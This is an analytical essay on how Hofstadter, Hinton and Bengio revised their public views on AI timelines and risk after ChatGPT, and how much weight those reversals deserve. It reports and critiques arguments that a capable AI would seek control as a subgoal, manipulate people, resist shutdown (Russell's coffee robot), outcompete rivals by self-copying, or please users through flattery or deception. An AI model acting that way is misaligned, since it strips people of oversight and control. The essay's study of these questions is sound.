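# Researchers who changed their public views on AI risk and timelines after 2022, and how much weight their reversals deserve

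## What AI researchers believed before ChatGPT, and the kinds of revision since

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, several leading AI researchers have said publicly that they were wrong about how soon machines would match people or how dangerous such machines would be. One of them is Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He had expected that nothing would come near the human mind for hundreds of years. In Amy Jo Kim's 2023 podcast interview *Doug Hofstadter*, he said that part of him now expected machines to eclipse humanity in five years, part of him expected it in 20, and part of him had no idea.

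When experts change their minds like this, outsiders may have good reason to take the new view seriously, since experts know the subject and few people enjoy admitting a large error in public. But they have also just shown that their earlier judgment on the same subject was badly off, and their new judgment may be no better. How much weight a change deserves depends on what the researcher believed before, which part of it they gave up, and why, so a general rule about trusting experts can't settle it. Here, *reversal* means a researcher's public statement that replaces a view they held before on AI capability, timelines or danger.

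### The common view before November 2022

Most machine-learning researchers thought that human-level AI was decades away. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, found that the median expert gave even odds of it arriving by 2040 to 2050. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, got a median of 45 years, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), using a survey from late 2019, got 2060. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies current systems, remembers similar views. The National (2023) quotes him as saying that "a few people believed" AI could get smarter than people, but most thought it was "way off", and he himself thought it was 30 to 50 years away or longer. Such recollections, given after a change of mind, can be inconsistent. Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*,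 reports that in March 2023 Hinton had given his old estimate as 20 to 50 years.

Expert panels treated danger from AI as a problem for later. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford University project, published its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, in 2016. Its 17-member panel (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) looked at eight areas of ordinary life, such as transport, healthcare and education, and saw no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. The next panel, in 2021, still classed every state-of-the-art application as narrow AI, meaning a system that excels at a specific task (AI100, *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*). In announcing that panel's report, Brown University (2021) singled out the risks of algorithmic discrimination and the use of AI for deliberate deception.

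The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from over 100 independent experts, describes some risks of general-purpose AI as already causing documented harm and others as uncertain but possibly severe. It contrasts with the 2016 panel's work partly because it was meant to assess risks at the frontier, while the panel set out to picture everyday life with AI in 2030.

The best record of researchers' views on language models is a survey that closed five months before ChatGPT appeared. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 327 active researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that develops ways for computers to handle human language. Only 17% agreed that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, even with all the data and computing power that this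 century might bring. Respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree, the largest gap between predicted and actual agreement in the survey. Half thought that some important problems would require explicit linguistic structure, such as word senses or syntax.

So far this looks like a field that ChatGPT would catch off guard. Other answers fit the picture less well:

- 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense.
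- 57% saw recent large models as significant steps toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The survey deliberately left the term undefined.
- 36% found it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some respondents objected that nuclear war was too strong a comparison and that they would have agreed to something milder, so Michael and colleagues take 36% to understate serious concern.

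The sample covers about 5% of the eligible authors and overrepresents the United States, where 58% of the respondents were based, compared with 35% of the members of the field's professional association. The US skew especially affects the first figure, because 61% of the Americans thought a text-only model could understand language, compared with 31% of the Europeans. The field as a whole may have been more sceptical than the even split suggests.

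Before ChatGPT, AI researchers broadly agreed that human-level AI was not close, and few expected scale alone to solve their field's problems. But they were already divided over whether a language model could ever understand anything and whether AI could go catastrophically wrong. Researchers who reversed their views in 2023 usually joined a camp that already existed.

### The minority who already disagreed

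The best-known members of that camp were Stuart Russell, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, co-wrote the standard AI textbook and in 2016 launched a research centre on keeping AI compatible with human interests. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that people might be unable to control a machine far more capable than themselves. Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had been warning about human extinction since the 2000s. In January 2015 dozens of other AI experts signed an open letter with Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk to call for research on how to avoid building something uncontrollable.

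A researcher could accept the majority's timeline and still share the minority's worry, so the two sides did not differ mainly about dates. In an article on the 2016 AI100 report that the website gotcha! reposted, Russell agreed with the panel that AI was not an imminent threat but wondered whether the panel was too optimistic. Max Tegmark, a physicist and the president of the Future of Life Institute, thought the panel had too hastily dismissed risks from unforeseen technological shifts.

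### The public events of late 2022 and 2023

Most of the reversals became public within a few months of one another, around five events.

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, that is, a neural network trained to predict text.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model.
- 22 March 2023: the Future of Life Institute publishes *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that asks all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually sign. They include Russell and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and a third colleague. Hinton does not sign.
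- 1 May 2023: the *New York Times* publishes an interview in which Hinton explains that he has left Google and wants to speak freely about the dangers of AI.
- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, publishes the Statement on AI Risk. Its single sentence asks the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same kind of priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio sign, and so do the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

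No pause followed the March letter. Yudkowsky thought it asked for too little, and Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, thought it promoted a science-fiction scenario at the expense of harms AI was already causing. Critics of the May statement suspected that companies were using talk of extinction as public relations or to shape regulation in their own favour.

Neither list of signatures is much use for counting changed minds, because agreeing with a sentence or a page of text doesn't show what someone believed a year earlier. Russell signed both and had been worried for years. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and one of the most persistent critics of large language models, also signed the pause letter, and a person can want a pause because they think the systems are unreliable.

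### Four things a researcher can revise

News reports tend to say that a scientist has "changed his mind about AI". That can mean at least four things.

1. What current systems can do: whether a language model reasons, for instance, or only produces text that looks like reasoning.
2. When AGI will come. A person's estimate of this is his or her *timeline*.
3. How dangerous it will be. People in the field often give this as a number, P(doom), the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, though they differ on what counts and by what date.
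4. What people should do about it, or say about it in public.

The four kinds of revision influence one another, but none of them requires the next. Someone who decides that a chatbot really reasons will probably shorten their timeline, and a shorter timeline leaves less time to make the systems safe. The minority had stressed before ChatGPT that these questions were separate. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a report on how AI research could help to avert human extinction, argued that AI could put humanity at risk without reaching human level, so the danger does not depend on AGI. Low opinions of current systems have also persisted since 2023. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, found that only 29% of 303 researchers from several fields regarded current language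 systems as intelligent. That figure does not show how many of the 303 worry about what such systems might do.

Hinton became more worried about AI without demanding that its development stop. Brown writes in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that he had long thought computer models less powerful than the brain, but by May 2023 he saw a fairly imminent existential threat. Hinton said that stopping might be rational but that it was naive to expect it, because companies and countries compete and fields like medicine stand to benefit. He did think that companies should not scale the systems up further until they understood whether they could control them. Two people with the same P(doom) can disagree about a moratorium just because they have different views on what rivals would do if one side held back.

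Hofstadter revised a different set of beliefs. He told Kim, in discussing current systems, that once words track the world coherently over a long time he has to grant them meaning, and that meaning brings ideas, then thinking, then some degree of consciousness. He said this while recalling that ChatGPT had recently given him a false proof that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd. He was much less definite about danger. He found it conceivable, though not clear, that the machines would destroy humanity, and he was terrified that people would become insignificant beside them. He proposed no policy and doubted that there was any way back.

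### Reversal and disclosure

A reversal is also different from disclosing a view long held in private, though the two look alike when the interview comes out. In a reversal, something recent changed an informed person's mind, and it makes sense to ask what that was, whereas someone disclosing an old view has only become willing to speak, and the evidence behind the view may be ten years old.

Hofstadter's interview is some of each. In public he had criticised GPT-2 and GPT-3, the predecessors of ChatGPT, and other sceptics cited him as an authority. In private he had voiced alarm since at least 2014, and well before ChatGPT he told a meeting of about 20 Google engineers that he was terrified. In the interview he traces his doubts to systems from about 20 years earlier, and he discusses the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, the programs that beat the best Go players, and the improvement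 of machine translation before he gets to chatbots. His change of mind therefore almost certainly began before ChatGPT, though ChatGPT may have completed it.

Hinton's case divides more cleanly into a change of belief and a disclosure. He said the change was real and recent, and Fortune (2023) quotes him as having "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. The disclosure came with his resignation. In a tweet of 1 May, which appears in TechSpot's *Artificial intelligence pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google over risks of emerging tech*, he wrote that he had left so that he could discuss the dangers without considering the effect on Google, and that Google had acted very responsibly. He also gave his age, 75, as a reason, and Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* reports that the job was part-time. He had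 already spoken publicly about AI while Google employed him, telling CBS in March that general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less.

It is hard to know how many other statements that spring revealed existing worries rather than a change of mind. In a text accompanying its one-sentence statement, the Center for AI Safety wrote that people still found it difficult to speak up about extreme risks and that the statement was meant to help. If that was right, some of the signatories had been worried for a while. If a researcher argued the opposite in print in 2021, the later statement is a reversal, but an outsider usually cannot tell when the researcher left no earlier record.

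### Credence and Bayes' rule

How far any of this should move an outsider is partly a question of arithmetic. A *credence* is the probability that a person gives to a claim, and an *update* is a change of credence in response to evidence. Bayes' rule fixes the size of the update, and it is simplest with odds. A credence of *p* corresponds to odds of *p* to 1 − *p*, so that 20% is 1 to 4. The rule is then:

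new odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before considering the evidence. The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance of rain this afternoon, and then sees her neighbour leave with an umbrella. He takes it on 60% of days when it later rains and on 10% of dry days, so the Bayes factor is 60 / 10 = 6. Her prior odds of 1 to 4 become 6 to 4, which is a credence of 6 / (6 + 4), or 60%.

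If the neighbour takes his umbrella every day, the Bayes factor is 1, and she should not change her estimate, however much he knows about the weather. The same is true if he took it only because he had read the forecast that gave her the 20%, since she has already counted that forecast.

To judge how strongly a researcher's reversal supports the claim that AGI will arrive within 20 years, an observer needs to estimate how likely the researcher would be to announce a reversal if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. The second probability is harder to estimate. A researcher might reverse because a chatbot startled him, or because colleagues he respects had just done so, and both could happen even if AGI were still a century away. The more likely a reversal is in that case, the closer the Bayes factor (the ratio of the first probability to the second) comes to 1, and the weaker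 the evidence.

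## Geoffrey Hinton: digital learning compared with the brain

Geoffrey Hinton gave technical reasons for his reversal, so an outsider can check them without guessing how easily he changes his mind. They concern a subject he knows as well as anyone. He began work on neural networks, programs made of many simple units with adjustable connections between them, as a graduate student in Edinburgh in the 1970s. Few researchers believed in the idea then, and Smithsonian Magazine recounts that weekly meetings with his doubtful supervisor sometimes ended in shouting. In the 1980s he and his colleagues proposed training networks by backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts the connections to reduce it. In 2012 he and two students built a network that learned to identify objects in photographs. Google bought their company, and for the next ten years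 he divided his time between Google and the University of Toronto. He shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024.

### The view he gave up

Hinton gave his fullest account of his earlier view in *The godfather of AI*, an interview for the *Spectator* (Lazarus, 2023). He said that for 49 of the 50 years he had worked on the subject, he believed that brains were better than neural networks, which were "kind of wimpy attempts to mimic the brain". On that view, the natural way to improve a network is to make it more like a brain, and a machine that outdoes people is a long way off. By May 2023 he had cut his estimate of the time until such a machine from up to 50 years to a tentative 5 to 20.

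The evidence Hinton singled out was that PaLM, a large language model at Google, could explain why a joke was funny. This shocked him, and he concluded that this "might just be a much better form of intelligence" that would replace people. But Google had announced PaLM in April 2022, so this ability alone can hardly explain why he changed his mind in early 2023. The rest of the explanation is his comparison of digital machines with brains.

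Hinton's earlier opinion about danger was much less developed than his opinion about brains. He had worried for years about autonomous weapons and about leaders such as Vladimir Putin using AI to spread fake news, but he told Lazarus that he had "always kind of ignored" the possibility of AI wiping out humanity. He replaced a view on capability and timing that he had worked with for decades, but his change on extinction was mostly that he started paying attention to it. His reversal on extinction would deserve more weight if he had examined the risk closely, dismissed it, and then been forced to accept it.

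### Leaving Google

The *New York Times* reported Hinton's resignation ten minutes before Lazarus met him at his home in north London. Hinton called his reasons "complicated". He mentioned his age, and said that his praise for Google would be more credible from outside and that people who work for an organisation censor themselves even if nobody tells them what to say.

Hinton did not resign in protest against Google. He said the company had long had chatbots but held them back until OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft forced it to compete. It is less clear how much he gave up by leaving, and whether that makes his warning more believable.

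Hinton was less settled on whether he regretted his work. The *Times* reported that he partly regretted his life's work. He told Lazarus that he didn't really have regrets, because when he chose the work the benefits had looked great and certain and the risks distant. The two answers are compatible, since a person can regret a decision and still think it was reasonable at the time. But the difference between them is a reason not to rely on any single quotation from that week.

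### Copies that pool what they learn

Hinton compared digital learning with the brain in "Two Paths to Intelligence", a public lecture at Cambridge on 25 May 2023, and gave a keynote with the same title to a conference of language researchers that July. His summary of the lecture appears in *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. On the first path, engineers make digital hardware so precisely that different machines can run exactly the same computation, which takes a lot of energy. On the second, a learning algorithm exploits the quirks of a particular piece of analog hardware. This needs very little power, but what the algorithm learns works only on that hardware.

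A human brain runs on about 30 watts, by Hinton's figure, but nobody can copy what it has learned into another brain. A digital network can outlast its machine, because anyone who has stored its connection strengths, or *weights*, can load them onto a new one. Copies of a network can also combine what they learn in a way that people can't. Suppose two copies start with the same value, 0.50, for a particular weight. One trains on medical texts and ends at 0.56, while the other trains on legal texts and ends at 0.48. Engineers average the two values and give the result, 0.52, to both copies. If they do this for every weight, each copy gains something of what the other learned. This works because a given weight does the same job in both copies. Two people's brains don't match in this way, so Hinton can pass on what he knows about quantum mechanics only by explaining it, which he called "a long,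 painful process" in the talk that Brown reported.

A network with a trillion weights, at 16 bits each, holds 16 trillion bits. A data centre can move that much data between machines in minutes, but sending it by speech would take roughly 53 billion sentences, or 13,500 years of non-stop talking. This estimate assumes that a 20-word sentence takes about eight seconds to say and contains about 300 bits of information. Ordinary text storage would use some 900 bits for the sentence, but English is predictable enough to compress.

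This makes the gap look bigger than it is, because the number of bits in the weights doesn't measure how much knowledge is shared. If a copy has just read a billion words, it can't have learned more from them than they contain. At 300 bits a sentence, that is 15 billion bits, about a thousandth of what the engineers have to send. A person could read those words aloud in under 13 years. Most of the advantage comes from the number of copies. Hinton compared them to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever any one of them learns (Fortune, 2023). If 10,000 copies each read a different billion words and then merge, every copy benefits from text that would take a person about 127,000 years to read aloud. Writing lets one author reach millions of people, but each of them still has to read the text.

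The mechanism is real, and it is close to how companies already trained large networks on many machines at once. But Hinton's phrase about sharing knowledge "instantly" leaves out some limits. The copies have to start from the same weights and merge often, since the average of two networks that have trained apart for a long time can be worse than either. The chatbots of 2023 also kept their weights fixed while they talked with users, so conversations didn't change the model until developers trained it again.

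### A trillion connections and 100 trillion

Hinton also based an argument about capability on the number of connections. Hamilton (2023) reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* that he estimated the technology underlying ChatGPT had between 500 billion and a trillion connections, compared with 100 trillion in a human brain, yet said GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person. In the talk that Brown reported, he said it knew a thousand times more. If the model has a thousand times the knowledge with a hundredth of the connections, each of its connections would hold 100,000 times as much as a connection in the brain. Hinton suggested that the model may have a "much better learning algorithm".

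All of these inputs are uncertain. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size when it released the model, and there is no accepted unit of knowledge, which may be why the multiple could go from hundreds to a thousand within days. The two kinds of connection also differ. A parameter, the usual word for a weight in a model, is a single stored number. A synapse is a living junction whose behaviour depends on its recent activity and the chemistry around it, and describing it fully might take many numbers. If a synapse can store more than a parameter, the brain has even more capacity and looks even more wasteful. But it looks less wasteful once we account for the great many synapses that serve sight, movement and the running of the body, which a comparison of general knowledge leaves out.

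The bigger problem is that the models train on far more words than a person hears. Someone who heard speech at 150 words a minute for eight hours every day would have heard about 525 million words by the age of 20, which is probably an overestimate. Language models of GPT-4's generation trained on hundreds of billions of words or more. At 500 billion, a model has read roughly a thousand times as much as the person has heard. If it also knows a thousand times as much, it has learned about the same amount per word, and the comparison no longer supports the claim that its learning algorithm is better.

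That isn't quite fair to Hinton either, because a "better" algorithm could be one that learns more from each example or one that stores more in each connection. By the figures above, a person has about 190,000 connections for every word heard by the age of 20, while the model has two for every word it was trained on. Brains have a short life and a huge number of connections, so they need to learn from few examples but can store information inefficiently. The model has far fewer connections and far more text, so it needs to store more in each connection. Hinton's numbers are decent evidence that backpropagation is very good at this, but no evidence that it learns more from a given experience. A child's experience also includes years of sights, sounds and handled objects that a word count leaves out.

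Hinton had an answer to the objection about data. Researchers used to say that networks needed far more time than people to learn something new. According to Hamilton, Hinton thought this was no longer true because GPT-4, once trained, could learn new things very quickly, much as a physicist takes in a new experimental result faster than a high-school student does. The analogy is good and does weaken the objection, since nobody counts a physicist's whole education as time spent understanding one result. But what GPT-4 learns from a few examples in a conversation doesn't change its weights, so other copies don't learn it unless someone gives them the same text. Copies can share what they learn through averaging, but that kind of learning is slow and needs enormous amounts of data. In 2023, the two advantages Hinton described, fast learning and sharing between copies, therefore belonged to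 different kinds of learning, and his argument is most alarming when one imagines a machine that combines them.

### Why a capable machine would seek control

Nothing so far is evidence about what a machine would try to do. A system could know a thousand times as much as any person, share everything with 10,000 copies of itself, and still do only what people asked.

Hinton argues that capable AI could become dangerous through *subgoals*, the intermediate aims that a system adopts to reach the goal someone gave it. In the talk that Brown reported, he said that AI lacks people's built-in motives, such as finding food and staying alive. But he argues that developers will let systems form their own subgoals because that makes them more efficient, and that gaining control is a useful subgoal for almost any goal. He gave Lazarus the example of a baby in a highchair who keeps dropping a spoon so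 that his mother will pick it up. The baby is learning to control her, which will help with whatever he wants next. Hinton says a machine wouldn't need a robot body to gain control, because it could learn manipulation from Machiavelli and every novel ever written, and get people to act for it.

The argument that a trained system would seek power was around long before 2023 and is central to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. PaLM's joke and the count of connections don't strengthen it but, if accepted, they mean it would start to matter sooner. Hinton therefore has more authority on the first part of his case, which concerns training methods he helped invent, than on whether a trained system would seek power, an old dispute he had only recently joined.

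The subgoal argument also depends on more than control being useful, since people never consider many of the means that would be useful to them. A system has to pursue a goal for long enough that gaining control would help, and its training has to leave it inclined to take control even when people would object. Hinton knew that he was describing a possibility. He asked Lazarus to imagine a household robot much smarter than its owner and to consider whether it would keep doing as it was told, then said that nobody knows.

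He also argued from evolution. If several AGIs exist and one makes more copies of itself, it will displace the others, and he saw no clear reason why being nice to people should help an AGI multiply. Being nice does help, however, as long as companies and customers decide which systems to copy, because they will copy the ones they like, much as breeders favoured friendly dogs. This selection can still go wrong, since a system may please people by flattering or deceiving them. But the ruthless competition Hinton described begins only once machines do their own copying, and by then people have already lost control.

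### LeCun and Marcus

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was then chief AI scientist at Meta, completely disagreed that machines will dominate people "simply because they are smarter", let alone destroy them, according to Smithsonian Magazine. He expected AI to bring a new renaissance instead.

Hinton tends to answer this objection by asking how many cases there are of a more intelligent thing being controlled by a less intelligent one. He told Lazarus that he knew of only one, a mother and her baby, and that evolution had wired the mother so that she can't stand the crying. The comparison is less decisive than it sounds, because every possible example comes from animals that evolved with drives of their own, which Hinton himself had said machines lack. If machines have no drives, the animal examples say little about them, and Hinton's case depends entirely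 on the subgoal argument. LeCun's objection to arguing from intelligence alone is therefore fair, but it leaves open whether a smart system that pursues goals would be safe.

Gary Marcus disputes an earlier step in Hinton's argument. He has long argued that language models reproduce patterns in text without a dependable model of the world, and that this is why they state falsehoods so fluently. If he is right, "knows a thousand times as much" is the wrong description of GPT-4. Hinton replies partly by pointing to the joke, which he thinks a system could not explain without understanding it, and partly with a theory of meaning. The University of Bristol's notice for his June 2025 talk, *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, summarises his claim that a tiny language model from 1985 showed how to unify two apparently very different theories of meaning. That network learned a set of features for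 each word and predicted the next word from how the features interacted. Hinton regards this as a small-scale version of understanding, in people as well as in models.

A single joke can't settle the matter, and neither can a list of blunders, since people who understand a subject also make mistakes about it. Marcus's objection is about the reliability of particular systems, so it has to be tested again with each new generation of models, whereas LeCun's would apply to a machine of any ability.

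### The risk estimates

Hinton's numbers for the danger have varied a good deal in form.

- In March 2023 a CBS interviewer asked him for the chance that AI would wipe out humanity. He answered that it was "somewhere between 1% and 100%" and not inconceivable, according to the transcript in *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*.
- In May 2023 he told Lazarus that he didn't want to give a number. When Lazarus pressed him he said, in what he called a very sloppy summary of Pascal, that with two alternatives and very little understanding one should say 50%.
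- In June 2024, in a recorded question-and-answer session with METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, he said that he personally put the risk above 50%, and that 10 to 20% was a plausible figure once he took account of everyone he knew.
- In December 2024 he gave a 10 to 20% chance of human extinction within 30 years. The *Guardian* reported this as *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024).
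- In 2025 TechSpot quoted him as giving a 10 to 20% chance that AI systems would take over, which he called "just a wild guess".

Pascal's rule can't support a forecast, because the probabilities depend on how the outcomes are divided. If the outcomes are extinction and survival, each gets 50%. Splitting survival into life under human control and life under machine control lowers extinction to 33%, even though nothing new has been learned. It seems best to read Hinton's 50% from May 2023 as his way of saying that he had no idea.

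Hinton's later figures look more stable than they are, because they refer to different events (extinction, a takeover or a catastrophe) and have different time limits or none. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, a report on one of his talks, gives his estimate as a 20% chance of catastrophic outcomes within 20 years. If the risk were the same every year, that would be about 1.1% a year, while 20% over 30 years would be about 0.7%, though Hinton was surely not calculating that precisely. His estimate had not obviously risen in December 2024 either, since he had used the same range in June, though without the 30-year limit.

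The METR session is the most useful of these sources because Hinton gave two estimates there, one above 50% and one of 10 to 20%, and explained the difference. He said he avoided giving the higher one because other people thought the risk was lower. News reports usually print only the lower estimate, while *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* prints only the higher one. That page is on the If Anyone Builds It website, which is for a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues for extreme concern.

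The size of the adjustment suggests that Hinton trusts his colleagues' judgment on this question much more than his own. If his own estimate was 50% and the people he had in mind averaged 5%, he would have to give his estimate a weight of about 22% and theirs 78% to end up at 15%, since 0.22 × 50 + 0.78 × 5 is roughly 15. The 5% is an assumption, but any low figure for the others gives a similar result.

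The two numbers are useful to an outsider for different purposes. The lower one, 10 to 20%, may well be the better forecast, because averages of many forecasts are usually more accurate than a single forecaster. But it already blends Hinton's own view with those of people he knows, presumably including LeCun, who plays down the existential threat. Averaging it with LeCun's view would therefore count LeCun twice. Combining several experts' opinions requires knowing what each thought before hearing the others, which for Hinton is the figure above 50%.

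Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, objected to giving such figures at all. According to an October 2026 report in Bengali by Ajker Patrika, he told the podcaster Ezra Klein that the 10 to 20% figure rested on neither science nor research, that a number doesn't become scientific because a scientist says it, and that such predictions do harm. He also said that all of Hinton's predictions had proved wrong, presumably thinking of the one about radiologists. Huang sells the chips that most AI systems run on, so he has commercial reasons to dislike the figure. But he is right that it didn't come from scientific research, and Hinton had already called it a guess.

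Hinton defended giving numbers for the risk in a *Guardian* interview that month. Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* quotes him as saying that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, and that the point of giving numbers is to say that the risk is serious. That is a sensible use of a rough number, but the argument would work just as well at 2%, since nobody would board that bus either. An observer doesn't need Hinton's exact figure to decide whether to take precautions, and can't treat it as a measurement.

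### Mothers and babies

In 2023 Hinton said that he had no solution, but by 2025 he had the outline of one, based on the single exception he had offered to Lazarus. He proposed that developers build something like maternal instincts into AI, so that it cares more about people than about itself (Zhao, 2025). In this picture, "we are the babies, and the AI is the mother". Such a system might be able to rewrite its own code, but Hinton thought it wouldn't use that ability to drop its concern for people, just as most human mothers wouldn't switch off their instincts even if doing so made life easier. He expected technology company leaders to dislike the idea because they assume that people must stay in charge.

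The proposal follows from his other beliefs. He said in One Decision's *The AI threat no one knows how to stop* that there was no chance of stopping AI development, and that the only hope was for a superintelligence, meaning a system far more intelligent than people, to be benevolent and not want to get rid of them. If development won't stop and people can't keep control of a more intelligent system by force, then that system has to want the right things.

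Hinton's plan for a motherly AI leaves nearly all the work still to be done. Evolution took a very long time to produce maternal care, and no one has a training method that reliably gives a machine a comparable attachment. Hinton himself pointed out a weakness in the comparison in 2023, when he told Lazarus that the gap in intelligence between a mother and a baby is small next to the one he expected between machines and people. His argument from evolution is also a problem for the plan, because a motherly AI that spends its resources on people might lose out to one that doesn't. The argument that mothers keep their instincts helps only after someone has installed the instinct in a machine. It is reasonable at that point, because an agent that cares about something has a motive to keep caring, since that thing would be worse off if the agent stopped.

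### His position in November 2026

Hinton's timeline has shortened slightly since 2023, when he gave a range of 5 to 20 years, or 2028 to 2043. In April 2025, according to Fortune, he told CBS that AI had developed faster than he had expected and that AGI could arrive in 10 years or less, or by 2035. The 2023 range has not yet begun, so it is too early to judge that forecast.

In early November 2026 he spoke to the *Guardian* again, before a screening of *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*, a documentary about him and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He said he was not a "doomer". NDTV's *Godfather Of AI Warns Of 'Chernobyl-Like' Blackout Event Soon* reports that he predicted a serious but recoverable AI accident within about a year. According to the article, his gut feeling was that people were "still in control" and might well avert a catastrophe if they made a big effort.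 NDTV also reports him as saying that humanity would have been better off never developing the technology. But the quotation in Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* begins "it might be that", which makes the claim much weaker and closer to what he told Lazarus three years earlier.

Hinton says his mood somewhat affects how he sees the risk. According to TheWrap's review, the film's director asked him, in coarser words, whether everyone was doomed. He answered that he really didn't know, but that when he felt slightly depressed he thought "people are toast". This candid admission fits his varying estimates, which have been above 50% and 10 to 20% for much the same risk.

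He had become more definite about policy and about whom to blame. In 2023 he blamed competition for the race and excused Google. Now he said that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman understood the risks but would rather have the money. He wanted an agency, like the US Food and Drug Administration, that would require companies to provide good statistical evidence that a model does more good than harm before releasing it. Portfolio's *Vérfagyasztó figyelmeztetés a Nobel-díjas tudóstól* (2026), a Hungarian report on the interview, says he also backed a plan supported by Finland's president and 32 other countries for mandatory testing, independent evaluation and common standards for the most advanced models. He expected it to become clear within a decade, perhaps sooner, whether humanity could manage the dangers, and he felt a duty to draw attention to them even if he had to sacrifice his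 scientific reputation entirely.

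## Yoshua Bengio: shorter timelines and a change of research

While Hinton retired and gave warnings, Yoshua Bengio stayed at the University of Montreal and turned his research from making AI more capable to making it safe. In August 2023 he published *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, a detailed account of what led him to make this change, partly to correct a BBC headline about his feelings. He had also been giving interviews on the subject for years, so readers can compare his recollections with what he said at the time.

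### What he said before ChatGPT

In January 2016, Bengio thought some people were "grossly overestimating" progress in AI. When Knight (2016), in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, asked whether AI might start improving itself and become hard to control, he answered that this was "not how AI is built these days". He said machines still needed people to label their training examples and didn't understand language, and that nobody had yet combined neural networks with reasoning and logic. His test for understanding language was whether a machine could read a paragraph and then answer any question about it reasonably, as a person would, which he thought was still far off.

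Bengio set this test seven years before he changed his mind, which helps his credibility because he is less likely to have just been dazzled by an impressive demonstration. By early 2023, chatbots could do roughly what he had described, with lapses, and they had learned most of it from unlabelled text. Of the gaps he listed in 2016, only reasoning clearly remained.

Bengio had also encountered the argument about control early on. In January 2017 he attended the conference that produced the Asilomar Principles, a set of 23 guidelines for AI. He told Conn (2017), in *Yoshua Bengio Interview*, that he hadn't thought much about AI safety before, but that the discussions there "left a strong impression on me" and that he found Stuart Russell's technical proposals inspiring. One principle was that designers should assure that a system's goals align with human values. Bengio signed, but thought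 "assured" was too strong because perfect alignment might be impossible. David Krueger, then a doctoral student in his lab, wrote in a comment under V_V (2016), *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, that he had discussed the issue with Bengio several times and had seen his view change ("he has moved on this issue").

In 2019 Bengio read a preprint of Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which argues that people could lose control of machines whose goals differ from their own. The same year Russell debated the question online with Yann LeCun. Russell gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It has no survival instinct, but it can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. Hinton made the same argument about subgoals in 2023. Bengio asked LeCun to respond to Russell's point, according to a repost by Parlons Futur, and the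 person who archived the exchange as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* praised Bengio for "great facilitation".

By his own account, Bengio understood the argument "intellectually". He kept working on more capable AI anyway, for four reasons. Human-level AI seemed "decades to centuries away". The systems in his lab were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He expected society to benefit greatly from AI long before it became dangerous. And AI that far off would probably work quite differently from current systems, which made it hard to design safety mechanisms for it.

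The other three reasons all depend on the first. If human-level AI is ten years away, the benefits no longer come long before the danger, and the dangerous machine probably resembles the ones already in the laboratory. A change in that one forecast was therefore enough to overturn the whole position.

### From looking for failures to a range of 5 to 20 years

When ChatGPT came out, Bengio's first reaction was to look for its failures. He found incoherent answers and took them as a sign that it was still far from what he calls "system 2" abilities, meaning deliberate, step-by-step reasoning. For almost a decade, his own research had aimed to give neural networks these abilities.

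Within a month or two, ChatGPT's successes impressed him more than its failures. He concluded that the best systems had mostly mastered language and were essentially passing the Turing test, in which a machine must converse well enough for people to mistake it for a person. He hadn't expected that at all. ChatGPT still made things up, but it usually produced at least "the appearance of reasoning".

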